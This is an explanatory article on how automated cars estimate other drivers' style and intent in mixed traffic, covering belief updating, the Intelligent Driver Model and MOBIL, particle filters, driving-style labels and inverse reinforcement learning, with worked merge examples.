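# How automated cars infer human driving style and act when intent is uncertain

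## Why an automated car has to guess what other drivers are like

Automated cars, which software drives with nobody steering or braking, already carry passengers in several cities. Waymo, the largest American operator, has driven more than 200 million miles this way (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Nearly all of this driving happens in mixed traffic, on roads shared with human drivers. These drivers differ in their habits, change their minds and look away from the road. The software cannot observe any of that directly, so it has to estimate how they will act from how their vehicles move. Research on the problem goes back decades. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, sorted 200 published models of driver behaviour by the task each one addresses.

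A highway merge illustrates most of the difficulty. An automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in a lane that ends 200 metres ahead, so it has ten seconds to move into the next lane at that speed. In that lane, a human driver is going at the same speed, ten metres behind the automated car's rear bumper. The automated car can merge ahead if the driver makes room; otherwise it has to brake and merge behind. The human driver then slows from 20 to 19 metres per second over one second.

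Although this looks like an invitation to move over, the size of the gap five seconds later depends on what the driver does next. If the driver keeps braking just as gently, the gap grows to about 28 metres. If the driver holds the new speed, it reaches about 15. If the driver speeds up again at the same gentle rate and settles at 21 metres per second, it shrinks to under 8 metres, and an automated car that moved over because of the early slowing has the other driver close behind it. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) compares a computer model with people in a simplified merge, and some of those people did brake briefly, then accelerate and go first.

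### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classic design as a chain of software modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception takes in raw sensor data. On Waymo's cars, lidar (laser ranging) measures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. Perception then produces a list of objects, with entries such as "car, next lane, ten metres behind, 19 metres per second". Prediction uses that entry to forecast where the car will go over the next several seconds, often as a few possible paths with a probability for each. Planning uses the forecasts to choose a trajectory for the automated car, meaning a path and a speed along it. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

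The list passed on at the first handover describes each vehicle as a box with a position and a speed, and contains nothing about the driver. Brown and colleagues formulate the problem mathematically by giving each vehicle a physical state *x* (position, orientation, velocity) and each driver an internal state *b* (goals, traits, a mental picture of the surroundings). The driver's next action depends on *b*. Sensors measure *x* fairly well, but no sensor measures *b*. The car therefore has to infer a plausible *b* from the history of *x*, then use it to predict the future *x*. Many different values of *b* fit the same short history, so the inference has no single right answer.

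Newer systems separate the modules less sharply. According to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, developers of modular systems tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, and the prediction module can produce futures that the planner cannot use. Many developers now train the modules together to drive well, while keeping some interpretable structure between them. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses the sensor data, a decoder both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory, and a separate layer checks that trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla and Wayve describe their systems in much the same way.

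In a merge, both modular and jointly trained cars choose a trajectory based on a guess about whether the other driver will yield. They differ mainly in where they store that guess. A modular car may store it as an explicit number, while a jointly trained one may spread it over thousands of learned internal values, where an engineer cannot simply look it up.

### Style, intent and momentary state

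Three quite different facts about the driver could explain the lost metre per second.

When a driver eases off and opens a gap near an on-ramp, the reason could be driving style, meaning the driver's lasting habits, such as the gaps they keep and how readily they give way. Someone who likes a long gap eases off whenever a car is just ahead in the next lane, and may not have thought about the merge at all. In that case, the gap will probably keep growing, and the driver will probably do the same at the next on-ramp.

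The slowing could reflect the driver's intent, meaning what they are about to do now. A normally pushy driver may have decided to let one car in, perhaps because the traffic ahead is stopping anyway. In that case, the slowing is weak evidence of what they will do a kilometre further on.

The slowing could also come from the driver's momentary state. A driver who glances at a phone may ease off the accelerator without noticing. The driver may then look up and accelerate back into the gap, or keep looking down and fail to react when the automated car moves across. This is the worst of the possibilities because the slowing looks like courtesy, but the driver hasn't seen the automated car.

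Brown and colleagues define intentions as what a driver is trying to do and traits as what shapes how the driver does it, so they put style in the same category as fatigue and distraction. It is still useful to separate style from these other traits because they last for different lengths of time. Evidence about a driver's style is still useful ten minutes later, but evidence about a glance at a phone is out of date within seconds. According to the review, software that keeps a running estimate can have trouble discarding old evidence when a driver suddenly changes behavior, while software that uses only the last few observations overreacts to noise. Most of the motion predictors in the review also assume that a driver's intentions and traits stay fixed for the whole forecast, so they are poorly suited to a driver who is about to look up from a phone.

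Style and intent are hard to separate in practice. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used recordings of a US highway to estimate how much weight each driver gave to other drivers' interests. In their detailed example of a merge, they estimate that the driver in the through lane is selfish at first, more cooperative a few seconds later as that driver drops back, and selfish again once the other car is in. Their method can handle these changes because it updates the estimate continuously. But a lasting habit does not change twice in one merge, so the estimate seems to reflect intent more than personality over those seconds.

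Some slowing has little to do with the driver. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people merge from eleven combinations of starting position and speed, ten times each. Ten of the combinations gave one car an advantage. In five of those, apart from rare collisions, the same car went first every time, whoever was driving, and in a sixth it did so in all but one trial. Pairs differed from one another only in a limited range of starting conditions. The researchers therefore object to an earlier study of congested highways that labelled drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed for it, since the cars' starting positions and speeds could account for much of the difference.

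Their simulator was very simple, with a view from above, no steering, no right of way and the same opponent for 110 merges, so the proportions will not carry over to a real on-ramp. But software on real roads still has to account for what most people would have done from the same position before it interprets a slowdown as courtesy. Real roads also have their own defaults. In the merging study in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), the car already on the highway stayed in front most of the time.

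The automated car may itself be the reason a human driver slows down. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) describes a scenario in which a human driver slowed on the way to an intersection where neither vehicle had to stop for the other. The paper suggests that the driver may have been hesitant about what the automated car would do.

### Why signals, eye contact and rules do not settle it

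An automated car has to guess what other drivers will do partly because they often signal late or not at all. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, examined 1,791 lane changes on highways around Gothenburg. Drivers signalled before starting to move across in 60% of them, only after starting in 33%, and never in 7%. They also cite an American study of crashes and near-crashes, in which drivers signalled 85% of planned moves to the left but only 24% of moves to avoid hitting something ahead, so signals tend to be missing when a move is most surprising. Drivers also often fail to signal at junctions. *Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* reports that they did not signal for 25% of left turns and 29% of right turns.

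A more basic obstacle in the merge is that the other driver is staying in lane, and a turn signal can't show whether that driver will yield. Drivers can flash their lights, honk or gesture, but they rarely did in the 701 encounters between vehicles and pedestrians that Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed in Leeds, Munich and Athens for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles flashed their lights or honked, and about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. Eye contact is also unreliable. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) found that more than 90% of people cannot make out a driver's gaze at 15 metres, or see the driver at all at 30. Both studies concern people on foot, so they bear on highway merges only indirectly. A good camera might see better than the human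 eye at those distances, but a driver's glance at the merging car doesn't show that the driver has agreed to let it in.

According to *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), a paper on how drivers communicate through their driving, drivers signal to each other through small changes in speed or trajectory. A speed change of one metre per second, for example, is ambiguous.

An automated car can't rely on traffic rules alone to predict whether another driver will yield. The British Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* states that its rules never give anyone the right of way and only advise when to give way to others. Even when a rule is clear about who should yield, drivers may not do so. Lee and colleagues observed a zebra crossing in Munich where pedestrians had priority, and about a quarter of the approaching vehicles did not slow for them. In some of those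 cases, the driver may not have been able to tell that the pedestrian meant to cross.

### Belief, cost and horizon

The software cannot find out which kind of driver it faces, so it can only estimate how likely each kind is. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to another driver's possible types or intents, and it revises them as the other car moves. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) illustrates this with a merge much like the one above. The belief covers aggressive, neutral and cooperative drivers. It starts out broad because the software has observed so little, and later in the merge most of the probability has moved to "cooperative". In the models that Brown and colleagues reviewed, probabilities over several intents were common, but nearly all the models that estimated traits used a single best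 value. Such software can assign a probability to whether a driver will yield while treating its estimate of the driver's habits as certain.

A cost function is the formula that scores each trajectory the car might take. It adds up penalties for things such as coming too close to another vehicle, braking hard or losing time, and the planner looks for the trajectory with the lowest total. (Schwarting and colleagues use rewards instead of penalties, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

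The planning horizon is how far into the future the planner adds up those costs. In the merge, a planner with a three-second horizon assigns almost no cost to waiting, because the end of the lane is ten seconds away and its cost is left out of the sum. A ten-second horizon includes that cost, but the planner then relies on forecasts of what the other driver will do ten seconds from now, which are much less accurate than forecasts of the next few seconds. Brown and colleagues note that forecasts that treat each vehicle separately lose accuracy quickly as the horizon grows.

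A little arithmetic shows how belief and cost work together. Let *p* be the probability that the driver yields, *W* the cost of waiting and merging behind, and *H* the cost of moving over in front of a driver who does not yield. Suppose that merging ahead costs nothing when the driver does yield. Then merging has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × *H* < *W*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *W*/*H*.

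If *H* is a hundred times *W*, the car should merge only when *p* is above 99%. The ratio is invented, and a real planner has more than these two choices, such as starting to move over and then backing out. Still, an error of a few percentage points in *p* can matter a great deal. If the software puts *p* just above 99% in situations where drivers actually yield 95% of the time, it will merge, and the true expected loss from merging will be five times the loss from waiting.

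The car can wrongly assume that a driver will yield, which ends in hard braking or a collision, or it can wait for a driver who would have yielded. Guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Waiting is also risky, because a car that stops at the end of its lane has to merge from a standstill, and drivers behind may not expect it to stop. Schwarting and colleagues note that a car that waits for an intersection to clear before turning left across oncoming traffic may never turn, because in congestion the intersection may never fully clear. *Pride and Prejudice* notes that human drivers can also exploit a cautious automated car and bully it, and people may learn to do so.

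Raising the threshold for *p* reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires a more accurate estimate of whether the other driver will yield, but only one of the mistakes is easy to find in the car's logs. When the car merges in front of a driver who won't yield, engineers can find the hard braking in the log. When the car waits and the other driver goes past, the log looks much the same whether or not that driver would have yielded.

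## Driving style as the settings of a driver model

A better estimate of whether a driver will yield requires a model of how people drive. A common model is a formula with a few adjustable numbers, or settings. The formula is the same for every driver, and a driver's style is the set of values that makes it match that person's driving.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). They wanted to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, and they gave every simulated driver identical settings. The model covers a single task, following the car ahead in the same lane, and it gives the follower's acceleration at each moment:

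acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*G*/*g*)²]

*G* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Three symbols describe the situation on the road. The follower's speed is *v*, the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead is *g*, and Δ*v* is how fast the follower is closing in, which is negative if the follower is dropping back. The second line calculates *G*, the gap the driver would like to have.

The remaining symbols are the driver's settings:

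- *v*₀ is the desired speed on an empty road.
- *T* is the time gap, the number of seconds the driver likes to stay behind the car ahead.
- *s*₀ is the standstill gap, the distance the driver leaves in a stationary queue.
- *a* is the driver's maximum acceleration.
- *b* is the braking the driver finds comfortable.

The exponent 4 controls how early the driver eases off when approaching the desired speed. Treiber and colleagues use the same exponent for every driver. They also include one more distance setting but set it to zero.

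Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the driver's maximum acceleration. The term (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ cancels it as the car reaches the desired speed, and (*G*/*g*)² makes the car brake when the actual gap is too short. On an empty road, *g* is very large, so the last term is close to zero.

Much of what people mean by driving style is captured by the time gap, *T*. Consider two drivers travelling at 15 m/s, the same speed as the car ahead, each with a standstill gap of 2 metres. A driver with a time gap of 1.8 seconds wants to be 2 + 15 × 1.8 = 29 metres behind that car, while a driver with a time gap of 0.8 seconds wants to be 14 metres behind. If both are 20 metres behind, with a desired speed of 120 km/h and a maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s², the model predicts that the 1.8-second driver will brake at about 1.6 m/s² and the 0.8-second driver will accelerate at about 0.7 m/s².

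The last part of *G* makes the driver look ahead. If a driver approaching a stationary obstacle needs a steady deceleration of *k* to stop in time, the model brakes at roughly *k*²/*b*. With *b* at 2 m/s², a driver who needs 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.5 m/s² at first and harder later, while one who needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8 m/s² until the emergency is over. This rule keeps IDM drivers from ever running into the car ahead, so forecasting other drivers with the IDM means assuming that nobody will rear-end the automated car.

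The highway merge shows another weakness of the model. Suppose the automated car moves over immediately, with the human driver ten metres behind and both travelling at 20 m/s. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) gives settings for a "normal" driver, and with those settings the formula makes the human brake at 13 m/s², although an ordinary car can manage only about 9 m/s². Later versions of the model correct for this. *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues, 2020) mentions an "Enhanced IDM" whose drivers do not over-react when someone cuts in.

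### Changing lanes with MOBIL

The IDM does not model lane changes. A companion rule called MOBIL, for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", adds them by using the car-following model to compare each affected driver's acceleration before and after a possible lane change. The change has to pass a safety test and an incentive test.

The merge passes the safety test if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a fixed limit, which Kesting and colleagues set at about 4 m/s². With both cars at 20 m/s, the smallest gap that passes is about 17 metres if the human driver has the settings of Kesting and colleagues' normal driver, 18 metres with those of their timid driver and 12 metres with those of their aggressive one.

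So the automated car may, counterintuitively, cut in closest to the aggressive driver, because "aggressive" in this model describes someone who is content to follow closely. Nothing in the formula represents a driver who speeds up to keep another car out.

The incentive test, which *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) sets out in full, is

own gain + *p* × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

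where each gain is a driver's acceleration after the lane change minus the acceleration before it. The threshold stops drivers from changing lanes for a trivial advantage. The politeness factor *p* is the weight the driver gives to the two followers. With *p* at 0 the driver ignores them, and with *p* at 1 their losses count as much as the driver's own gain.

In an invented example, a driver would gain 0.6 m/s² by changing lanes, the new follower would lose 1.0, the old follower would gain 0.3, and the threshold is 0.2. The left side is 0.6 when *p* is 0 and 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, so the driver changes lanes in both cases. When *p* is 1, the left side is −0.1 and the driver stays in the lane. Politeness can also affect the driver in front. According to the abstract of *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, a "pushy" driver can induce a slower one ahead to move out of the way.

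Politeness resembles social value orientation, the weight on other people's interests that Schwarting and colleagues estimated from highway recordings. Politeness is harder to measure than a time gap. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) finds too few lane changes in highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, to estimate MOBIL's settings reliably, so it uses standard values from the literature. A simulated driver's politeness may therefore be a conventional value rather than one measured from real driving.

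MOBIL also describes the driver who changes lanes, but in the merge the uncertainty is about what the driver who stays in lane will do. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) models that driver with an extension of the IDM that has a cooperation setting. A driver with a setting of 1 slows to let the merging car in, while a driver with a setting of 0 ignores that car until it has passed the merge point.

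### Bayes' rule and the ten video frames

Software can estimate a driver's settings offline, before the drive, or online, during it. As *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) explains, offline methods pool recordings of many drivers and have no strict limit on computing time, but they don't capture how individual drivers differ. Online methods fit the settings to one driver, using whatever data and time are available.

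Offline estimates also involve more human judgement than they appear to. Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* that supposedly automatic calibration depends on much manual work that researchers rarely document, such as choosing each setting's allowed range and leaving some settings out.

The simplest online method is to define a few driver types or intents and update the probability of each with Bayes' rule. The software multiplies the old probability of each type by the probability that a driver of that type would do what the car has just observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

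In the merge, suppose the prior (the probability before any evidence) that the driver will yield is 0.7. Suppose also that a driver who is going to yield slows slightly with probability 0.6, and one who isn't does so with probability 0.2. If the car detects a slight slowing, its belief that the driver will yield rises to (0.7 × 0.6)/(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42/0.48 = 0.875. These numbers are invented, and a real prior should depend on the cars' positions and speeds, as Siebinga and colleagues' merges suggest.

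*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* adds a second layer to this calculation. A driver can yield by easing off gradually or by braking suddenly, so the software keeps a weight for each way of yielding and averages over them. It repeats the update with every new observation.

Repeated updates can easily count the same evidence more than once. A camera running at ten frames per second records a one-second slowing as ten frames. If the software treats each frame as a separate observation, it multiplies the odds of yielding by three (0.6/0.2) ten times. The odds start at 7 to 3 and end at about 138,000 to 1, a probability above 0.9999. Counting the slowing once gives odds of 7 to 1.

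This repeated multiplication is valid only if the frames are independent once the driver's type is known. They are not, because a driver who is easing off the accelerator in one frame is almost certainly still doing so a tenth of a second later. The probability that a driver who won't yield produces all ten frames is therefore close to 0.2, the probability that such a driver slows at all. The software instead used 0.2 to the tenth power, which is about one in ten million.

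The software's estimate is therefore overconfident. It gives a driver who slows like this a 0.9999 probability of yielding, but only seven in eight such drivers (0.875) do. Under the earlier 99% threshold, the car would wait if it used the true probability. Instead it merges, and its expected loss is 12.5 times the loss from waiting. A faster camera would push the estimate even closer to 1, although the driver has done nothing more.

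The same mistake can also make a car too cautious. A steady speed has probability 0.4 for a yielding driver and 0.8 for the other kind, so observing it should lower the car's belief that the driver is the yielding kind from 0.7 to 0.54. If the car counts the steady speed as ten independent observations, that belief falls to 0.002.

*Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) measures how long a driver's deviations from the model last. Zhang and Sun fitted the model to ten cars and ten trucks in the highD dataset, each following another vehicle for at least 50 seconds. The deviations remained clearly correlated for about 1.6 seconds and slightly correlated up to about 5 seconds, with no positive correlation beyond that. Under the fitted curve, deviations a tenth of a second apart have a correlation of about 0.998, so the second observation adds almost no information.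 In a ten-second merge, an automated car may get only a few independent observations of the other driver.

The memory could be longer. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023) used a more flexible model of the errors and concluded that software should consider the past ten seconds of driving.

Ignoring the correlation distorts the estimated settings as well as the confidence in them. When Zhang and Sun treated each moment as independent, they estimated that a typical driver had a time gap of 0.98 seconds and a comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s². When they modelled the correlation, the estimates rose to 1.18 seconds and 2.1 m/s². A simpler fix is to give each frame less weight, so that the ten frames together multiply the odds by three, but this requires knowing how long one piece of behaviour lasts.

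### Particle filters for continuous settings

A time gap can take any value, so a short list of types represents it only crudely. For continuous settings, the rescaling step in Bayes' rule becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. A particle filter approximates the answer with many guesses, called particles, each a complete set of driver settings.

At each time step, the software runs the driver model one step forward with each particle's settings and compares the predicted position with the car's actual position. It gives higher weights to particles that predicted well. It then draws a new collection at random in proportion to the weights, so accurate particles tend to be copied and inaccurate ones tend to drop out. If a driver stays 14 metres behind the car ahead at 15 metres per second, and the standstill gap is 2 metres, the surviving particles cluster around a time gap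 of 0.8 seconds.

Sometimes the particles collapse onto one region too early and the filter can no longer recover. To prevent this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues' 2020 filter adds a little random noise to the best-scoring fifth of the particles at each step.

They tested the filter on 30 highway scenes of 20 vehicles each, half from US Highway 101 and half from the German highways in highD. On the US 101 scenes, the filter's typical position error five seconds ahead was 5.9 metres, compared with 27.8 metres for the IDM with default settings, so fitting each driver greatly reduced the error. But assuming that every car would hold its current speed gave an error of only 6.2 metres. On the highD scenes, that assumption was more accurate than the filter, with an error of 2.4 metres compared with 8.0. The filter was clearly more realistic on the US 101 scenes, where its cars never collided and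 the constant-speed cars collided about 113 times.

One likely reason for the poor German result, suggested by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, is that the filter left the time gap and the standstill gap at their defaults. It estimated only the desired speed and the amount of randomness in the driver's acceleration. The test therefore shows little about how well software can learn the setting that matters most for following distance. The filter was also slow, taking 30 seconds on a desktop processor to handle five seconds of traffic.

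The filter is also vulnerable to the frame-counting problem because it treats the randomness at each time step as independent, and five seconds of driving contain 50 steps in the American data but 125 in the German data.

Another difficulty is that each setting can be inferred only in certain situations, and more computing power would not change that. A driver reveals a desired speed on an open road, a time gap while following steadily, and a comfortable braking level while closing in on something slower. Zhang and Sun's recordings contained no free driving, and their estimate of one car driver's desired speed ranged from about 16 to 30 metres per second, depending on which version of the statistical model they used. The ten seconds before a merge may not include the situation that reveals the setting the automated car needs.

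One way to address this is to assume that the settings are correlated. In *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases* (2022), each simulated driver has an aggressiveness between 0 and 1, and the software draws every IDM setting from a distribution centred on that number. A short time gap then suggests that the driver also accelerates hard.

A 2017 simulator study by Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues, *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, gives some support for this. The 15 participants each followed a car, and their styles ranged from following closely and jerkily to keeping a distance and driving smoothly. The paper notes that empirical research had not yet tested whether separate habits, such as following closely and cutting in often, go together.

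### What "aggressive" means

Researchers often reduce the settings to three labels, usually aggressive, normal and conservative (or cautious, or timid). The same label can mean very different things, as two sets of IDM settings show. Kesting and colleagues chose typical values for each kind of driver by reasoning, for instance, that an aggressive driver likes to tailgate. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) instead tries out settings in simulation and keeps those that produce suitably aggressive or conservative behaviour.

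| Settings from | Label | Time gap (s) | Standstill gap (m) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Comfortable braking (m/s²) | Desired gap at 15 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesting and colleagues | Timid | 1.8 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 31 |
| | Normal | 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 24.5 |
| | Aggressive | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 16 |
| *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* | Conservative | 3.0 | 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 51 |
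| | Moderate | 1.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 17 |
| | Aggressive | 0.5 | 1 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The "moderate" driver in the 2022 paper follows at almost the same distance as Kesting and colleagues' "aggressive" one. The 2022 paper also sets its aggressive driver's comfortable braking at 12 m/s², which is harder than an ordinary car can brake. An automated car tested against one paper's aggressive drivers has therefore not necessarily been tested against drivers like the other's.

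Some schemes define driving style without using following distance. In the driving benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the style labels refer to the rewards and penalties used to train simulated drivers. Aggressive drivers receive a tenth of the normal penalty for a collision. Cautious drivers receive the normal collision penalty but differ from normal drivers in other ways, such as having a lower speed limit.

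Psychologists mostly label driving styles using questionnaires. One of the best known is the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, which researchers in Israel created in 2004. According to *The Bulgarian Version of the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory*, the original has 44 items and measures eight factors, including positive habits that earlier questionnaires mostly left out.

The style categories differ between versions of the questionnaire, even within the same language. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of personality traits on driving style*, gave a Chinese version to 296 drivers and ended up with 12 items and four styles: risky, careful, anxious, and a combined "angry-high-velocity" style. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Attitudes Toward Accompanied Driving* uses another Chinese version, with 32 items and also four styles, but there angry driving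 is a separate style and high speed has no category of its own.

The reliability scores for that version range from 0.76 to 0.89. They show that people answer related items consistently, not that they drive the way they say they do. An automated car also can't give the questionnaire to the drivers around it.

Engineers more often sort recorded movements into groups. In *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives*, Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) cut nearly five hours of simulator driving by 17 people into 2,763 segments, grouped these into five kinds and scored them for risk. An optimiser then chose the cut-offs between cautious, average and aggressive driving. Segments average about six seconds, so a driver can be classed as aggressive and then cautious within the same minute.

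That is close to the opposite of how psychologists use the term. Itkonen and colleagues adopt a definition of style as a habitual way of driving, and they find no consensus in psychology on how to categorize styles. Some newer software drops the categories. One version of the planner in *PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) codes style as two numbers, one for how aggressively the car speeds up and slows down and one for how aggressively it steers.

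### How stable a driver's style is

Estimating style is worthwhile only if drivers differ from one another more than each driver varies, as they seem to in following distance. Itkonen and colleagues cite a study by Pariota and others in which many people drove the same instrumented car, so the vehicle could not explain differences between them. The variation between drivers was substantially larger than the variation within each driver. Itkonen and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that drivers have individual habits, although each person drove for less than an hour in a single session. The researchers asked participants to drive normally and set no deadline, so the results do not show how the same people drive in a hurry.

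*The Relationship Between Drivers' Cognitive Fatigue and Speed Variability* followed 21 people through four stretches of monotonous driving and found no significant change in how much their speed varied. The researchers also divided the drivers into a steady group and a variable group, and the difference between the groups persisted with a large effect size (η² = 0.538, roughly the share of the variance that the grouping explains). This effect size overstates the evidence for stability because the researchers formed the groups by speed variability. The gap between the groups also shrank by more than half from the first driving session to the second, then widened again.

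Labels are less stable than these measurements suggest. In *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment*, 13 of 23 participants kept the same label throughout. Eight moved between moderate and one of the extremes, and two switched between aggressive and conservative. Some drivers may have changed labels because they started near a cut-off, but that hardly explains the two who switched between the extremes.

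Consistency may be part of a person's driving style. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) compared drivers who each used the same vehicle throughout, and most of the mild drivers varied little in how they drove. The drivers who varied most came from the normal and dynamic groups. If this holds more widely, an estimate from a few seconds of driving is most reliable for mild drivers, who pose the least danger.

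Traffic also changes how people drive. Kesting and colleagues report that most drivers leave longer time gaps after being stuck in a jam for a while. In their model, the time gap drifts towards 1.8 times its usual value, with a typical adjustment time of five minutes. A normal driver with a time gap of 1.5 seconds would reach about 2.3 seconds after five minutes at a standstill, which is longer than the timid driver's 1.8 seconds. Software that first observed this driver at the end of the jam would wrongly attribute the long gap to the driver's character instead of the traffic.

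A driver's averages take many trips to settle, but an automated car in a merge has only a few seconds to observe the driver. *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior* found that for speeding and phone use, most drivers needed roughly 50 to 120 trips, and that harsh braking followed no common pattern.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues assume in their filter that a driver's settings stay fixed over the modeled period, and they leave changing settings to future work. Zhang and colleagues describe a later approach that lets each IDM setting drift over time. A filter built that way can track how a driver's settings change as the driver leaves a traffic jam.

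## Driving style as preferences, and as patterns learned from data

A setting such as the time gap describes how a person follows the car ahead, but not whether that person will make room for a merging car. Software can instead estimate what the driver wants, such as a quick trip, a smooth ride or an easy merge for the other car, and predict what someone with those wants would do next. It can also use a neural network to reduce each driver's recent motion to a few numbers that help with prediction, without estimating what the driver wants.

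### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains software to behave in ways that earn a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Researchers who apply it to driving assume that people choose paths much as a planner does, by roughly minimising a weighted cost. Most papers write this as maximising a reward.

Researchers begin by choosing features, meaning measurable things a driver might care about. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, used four: keeping to a preferred speed, staying near the centre of the lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. The reward of a path is the weighted sum of its features:

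reward = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + *w*₄*f*₄

The features *f* are the same for everyone, and the weights *w* differ from driver to driver.

Since nobody drives perfectly, the method also needs a rule that allows for imperfect choices. The usual one is the noisily rational choice formula:

P(path) = exp(*β* × reward of that path) / sum of exp(*β* × reward) over all possible paths

Here *β* is the rationality parameter. When *β* = 0 the driver picks paths at random, and when *β* is large the driver almost always takes the best one. The software searches for the weights that make the driver's actual path most probable.

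An invented example shows how the search works. A driver can approach an exit briskly or smoothly, and the brisk approach saves 2 seconds but adds 3 units of discomfort. Each unit of discomfort counts as −1, each second saved counts as *w*, and *β* is 1, so the reward for the brisk approach is higher by 2*w* − 3. The driver takes the brisk approach 8 times out of 10, which saves 1.6 seconds on average. If the software starts with *w* = 1.5, the two approaches have equal reward, so the model takes the brisk one half the time and saves only 1 second on average. The software then raises *w* until the model also saves 1.6 seconds on average, which happens at about *w* = 2.2. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer preferences from travel behaviour, gives the general rule, which is to adjust each weight until the model's expected total for that feature matches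 the observed total.

Researchers can fit one set of weights to many people or a separate set to each. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fits separate weights to individual drivers on US Highway 101, and the weights for one overtaking driver favor speed over comfort.

### What the rationality parameter can hide

In the formula, *β* multiplies the reward, so doubling *β* and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Software therefore cannot distinguish a driver who cares a lot about time and comfort but chooses carelessly from one who cares less but chooses carefully. With enough varied choices, it can learn how a driver trades seconds against discomfort, but not *β* separately from the size of the weights. Many methods leave *β* out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

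Whether the noise comes from the driver is also debatable. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) assume that drivers always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random only because an observer cannot see everything that matters to them. They show that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the most common version, is a special case of this model. If the automated car is missing information, such as a cyclist that only the other driver can see, better sensors or more features would reduce the noise, but the car has to accept noise that comes from careless driving.

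### Testing the weights on real lane changes

A set of weights can make a recorded path look probable and still produce poor driving. Siebinga and colleagues tested this with a driver model from one of the first planners designed to account for human reactions. They tried to fit separate weights to each of the 5,581 single lane changes to the left in 57 of the highD recordings.

The fit failed for 2,302 of them, or 41%. In nearly all the failures, the calculation seemed to be heading towards rewarding deviation from the preferred speed. The researchers had used each vehicle's highest recorded speed as its preferred speed, which may be a poor assumption in real traffic.

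They then put the 3,279 successfully fitted models back into the situations they came from, with perfect knowledge of where every neighbouring car would go. Every human driver had changed lanes, but only 40.2% of the models did, while 26.7% hit another vehicle, 15.0% left the road and 18.1% stayed behind the car ahead. One reason this can happen is that the fitting method allows for imperfect human driving, whereas the model maximizes the fitted reward.

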